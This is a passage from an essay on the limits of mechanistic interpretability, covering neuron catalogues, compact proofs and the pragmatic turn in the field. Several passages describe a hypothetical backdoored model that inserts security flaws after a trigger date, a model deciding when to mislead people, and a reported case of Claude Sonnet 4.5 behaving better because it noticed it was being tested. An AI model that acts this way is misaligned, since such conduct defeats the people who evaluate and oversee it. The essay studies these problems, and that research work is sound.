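- A model predicted the neuron's activity token by token from the description. Putting the predicted values in place of the real ones undid 73% of the damage from silencing the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be undone.
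- A model used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The third result is the most impressive, because a description that only summarised known examples would be unlikely to produce it. The 95% is less useful than it sounds for finding rare dangers. If a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, and the description wrongly predicts that it will fire on 5% of the others, there would be about 50 false alarms for every real case. Random text is also an easy comparison, since a passage about Colorado is much easier to tell from a random passage than from one about Utah.

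### What the catalogues leave out

The sparsity result looks weaker in a wider test. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if their loss may rise by the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. It also rose in the three other families of ordinary models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

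Goodfire's own model was also less sparse than the headline figure suggested. It has one shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, and it needed 12% if the neurons to keep were chosen from a single pool. In two other models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. The same check has not yet been done on the Goodfire model.

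A 2.9% rise in loss isn't negligible either, since by the previous section's conversion it makes the model perform like an intact one about 70% of its size. The reduced model loses the weak activations, which are also the hardest to describe.

Short descriptions can also hold only a limited amount of information. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons. Describing each in twenty words would take about 9 million words, or roughly 92 million bits at 10 bits per word. The estimates of memorisation capacity imply that a model of this size could store between 6 and 29 billion bits. If the model uses most of that space, the descriptions would contain at most about 1.5% of what it stores. A reader could learn from them which neuron concerns Colorado, but not every fact about Colorado that the model stores.

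Another objection concerns the text on which Goodfire tested its descriptions. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the choice of prompts matters a great deal because interpretability is valuable mainly for predicting what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. The proposed tests cover patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, strings known to make models malfunction, system prompts and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The essay also argues, reasonably, that an explanation should tell a researcher more than reading the prompt would. Until someone runs such tests, the catalogue is best supported on ordinary text, where people can often guess the model's behaviour anyway.

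A complete set of labels also wouldn't explain a complicated behaviour. To follow one prediction by the largest Gemma 3 model, a researcher would need the labels of up to 286,000 neurons and an account of how they affect one another. Several researchers doubt the wider claim, according to the newsroomamerica.com article. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

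These objections count against the catalogue as a basis for enumerative safety, but not as a search tool. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons used this way have already helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

### Leaving the tables closed

Another response is to leave the tables unexplained and study only the computation that uses them. This extends the Google DeepMind team's advice to treat the athlete lookup as a black box. Lawrence Chan, an interpretability researcher who commented on that work, saw pure memorisation, for example of canary strings, as a good reason for pessimism about explaining whole models.

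Chan hoped that no "interesting" cognition depends largely on memorisation of this kind. Researchers might never learn how a model stores the facts behind a dangerous capability, or even what all the facts are, but they could still recognise the circuits that use them. Suppose a model plans a cyberattack. It needs thousands of stored details about software, but it also has to choose a target, order the steps and react when one fails. If it follows the same general procedure each time it plans, understanding that procedure would show what the model is doing, whichever details it looks up.

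AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is a precedent. Most of its performance comes from a search procedure its engineers wrote and from training against itself. People can understand both without knowing why its neural network rates a given position highly. A language model has no such hand-written procedure, so researchers would have to find the equivalent in its weights.

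The weight edit by Merullo and colleagues gives the hope some support, because OLMo-2 7B lost most of its recitation but kept its logical reasoning. The edit also made the model worse at arithmetic, so some calculations that people would count as reasoning depend on the specialised weights too.

The hope would fail in three kinds of cases. In one, the knowledge itself is dangerous. A model that has memorised a method for making a pathogen can recite it with the same circuits it uses to recite a bread recipe, so only the stored contents differ. Shone and Dunlap's work on models that appeared to have forgotten hazardous knowledge shows why it can be useful to inspect the list itself.

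A hidden trigger would be another. Suppose a model behaves normally until it reads a particular date, and from then on inserts security flaws into the code it writes. The circuits that adapt its writing to the context may be ordinary ones that it also uses to write formally for lawyers and simply for children. Only the table entry linking the date to the flaws is unusual, and a researcher who understood every other part of the model could miss it. Chan's approach could still help while the model is running, because whichever circuit produces the flaws has to become active, and a monitor could watch for that. But the approach could not show in advance that no such entry exists.

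The hope would fail most completely if the reasoning were itself a list. A model might decide when to mislead people through thousands of narrow detectors, one for tax questions and another for job references, with no common procedure or shared coordinates. Such a heuristic ensemble would have no boundary between a table and the circuits that read it. Researchers don't know how much of a model's judgement works like this.

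### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

With both the catalogue and the closed table, people have to judge whether an explanation is good enough. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) replaces this judgement with a measurement by turning an explanation into a mathematical proof that a model reaches at least a certain accuracy. A good explanation allows a short proof with a guarantee close to the true accuracy, whereas a poor one means either a longer proof or a weaker guarantee.

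They trained 151 tiny transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and the models averaged 99.92% accuracy. The team then reverse-engineered them with the usual tools and found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of one in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. For the sequence 17, 45, 42, 9, the head gives 45 about 41 times as much attention as 42 and nearly 98% of the total, so the model outputs 45.

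Proving the model's accuracy without any explanation of how it works requires running it on all 64⁴ sequences, or about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy, but takes around 140 trillion arithmetic operations and would be infeasible for a larger model.

The team shortened this by using the structure of the model. An attention head outputs a weighted average of what it reads, so if the model is right when the spare places in a sequence hold only 17s and when they hold only 42s, it is also right when they hold one of each. The team therefore only had to check sequences with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. It also assumed the worst order of the numbers in each case instead of checking every order. This cut the work to about 34 million operations, four million times fewer, and the guarantee fell only to 95.3%.

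Further proofs use the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size. They group all numbers well below the largest instead of checking each one separately, and they count the whole group as wrong if any member might produce an error. These proofs take about 2 million operations but give a much weaker guarantee.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
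|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | Nothing | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Check sequences of up to three numbers | The separate paths through the model | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Group the small numbers | Also that attention grows with size | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Simplify attention to one direction | Also that size is nearly all that matters | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

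The counts of operations and unexplained numbers are all rounded to powers of two, so the small difference in operations between the last two proofs means little. The team tried 102 proof strategies in all, and shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees.

Much of the loss arises because the team has to assume that each part of the model the explanation doesn't cover takes the value that does the most damage. Suppose one part adds 10 points to the right answer when the largest number is even and nothing when it is odd, and another part does the opposite. Together they always add 10 points. But if the team takes the worst case of each part separately, each adds 0, so the guaranteed total is 0. The team reduced this problem by moving whatever depends only on a quantity the parts share into one term before taking the worst case. Without this step, the guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

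The last column of the table comes closest to measuring how much of the model remains a list. It counts the numbers still needed to specify the model's behaviour, given the structure that the proof uses. With no explanation, this means one score for each of the 64 possible answers on each sequence, or about 1.1 billion numbers. The best explanations leave 4,000 to 8,000, but the models have only 8,320 weights, so even the shortest explanation is about half as long as the model. Some of what remains is a table of individual cases. The team couldn't find a short way to verify that the head copies numbers correctly, so their proofs still work out its effect for every pair of the 64 numbers.

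### Why noise blocks shorter proofs

Gross and colleagues ran into a harder obstacle than tables and called it compounding structureless noise. The matrix that determines attention in these models is the product of several smaller matrices. It consists almost entirely of one pattern, in which attention increases with size. The next-largest pattern is about 620 times weaker, so approximating the matrix by the first pattern alone causes little error.

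A shorter proof would skip the multiplication and approximate each of the smaller matrices by one pattern. Each approximation introduces a small error, and in the real model the errors don't add up to much. But the team couldn't explain why, so they had to assume the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

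For example, if 100 independent errors of size 1 have random signs, their total is typically about 10. If a proof can't rule out that they all have the same sign, it has to allow for 100. Multiplication across many layers makes the gap much wider. The team suspects that there is often no short, understandable reason why the noise in a network stays small.

A table of independent facts isn't much of a problem for a proof, because each entry adds only one more case to check, so 1,500 athletes need 1,500 checks. Noise from many small parts is harder to handle because it affects every input at once, and a proof has to account for how the parts combine. A model's weak activations could therefore be harmless on nearly all text and still prevent anyone from proving it. When Tigges and colleagues set them to zero, loss rose by only 2.9% on average.

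*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to score any explanation of a mechanism, because the method measures both accuracy and simplicity. The experiment used a model much simpler than a language model, with one layer and no MLP, on a task with a known answer. A guarantee of average accuracy also doesn't guarantee safety. The 95.3% bound permits any output on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, more than enough to include a hidden trigger. The method allows other measures of performance, so researchers could try to bound the chance of a harmful output instead, but they would first have to define that output precisely. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with arguments about what typically happens, which could shorten the proofs but would give less certainty about rare cases.

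### The turn to pragmatic goals

In 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team now picks problems that suit its skills and are on the path to making advanced AI go well. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which have measurable results and are chosen so that success on them would be evidence of progress towards the larger goal. Nanda, who leads the team, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead.

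The team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour in its existing tests had fallen to 0% because the model had become better at noticing that it was being tested. Interpretability researchers found a direction in the activations associated with this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need to understand the rest of the model, because they were looking for one thing and could see its effect on behaviour. They showed that misaligned behaviour was present, but they had only partly removed the awareness, so they couldn't conclude that 8% was the true rate.

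Disappointment with sparse autoencoders also contributed to the change. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately these dictionaries reconstruct activations for a given number of active features. The team writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this taught them little, because nobody knew how small the error had to be or what a smaller error would make possible. They learned more from concrete tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built on a few dictionary features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. Dictionaries also did poorly at removing knowledge from models, though they remained useful for discovering things nobody had expected. The team doesn't rule out that ambitious reverse engineering could work with more time, and doesn't want everyone to stop pursuing it.

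One long-time sceptic, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety, welcomed the pragmatic turn but thought the failure had been entirely foreseeable. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that people who plan for a particular effect rarely make major discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only projects that might have an effect within ten years. He saw the turn as one more sign that much of the field no longer aims to solve alignment. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these can substantially reduce the risk from AI.

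*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the more practical complaint that proxy tasks compare interpretability methods, which take a lot of resources, with methods that never look inside the model and don't need those resources. Work then survives if it wins the comparison, even if it explains nothing. The essay's example is a newer kind of tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences. Researchers can't trace which part of an activation led to a sentence, and the tool can invent thoughts that the model didn't have. This is a serious risk when people use the tool as a monitor, but a good proxy task would include cases with known answers and count invented thoughts as errors.
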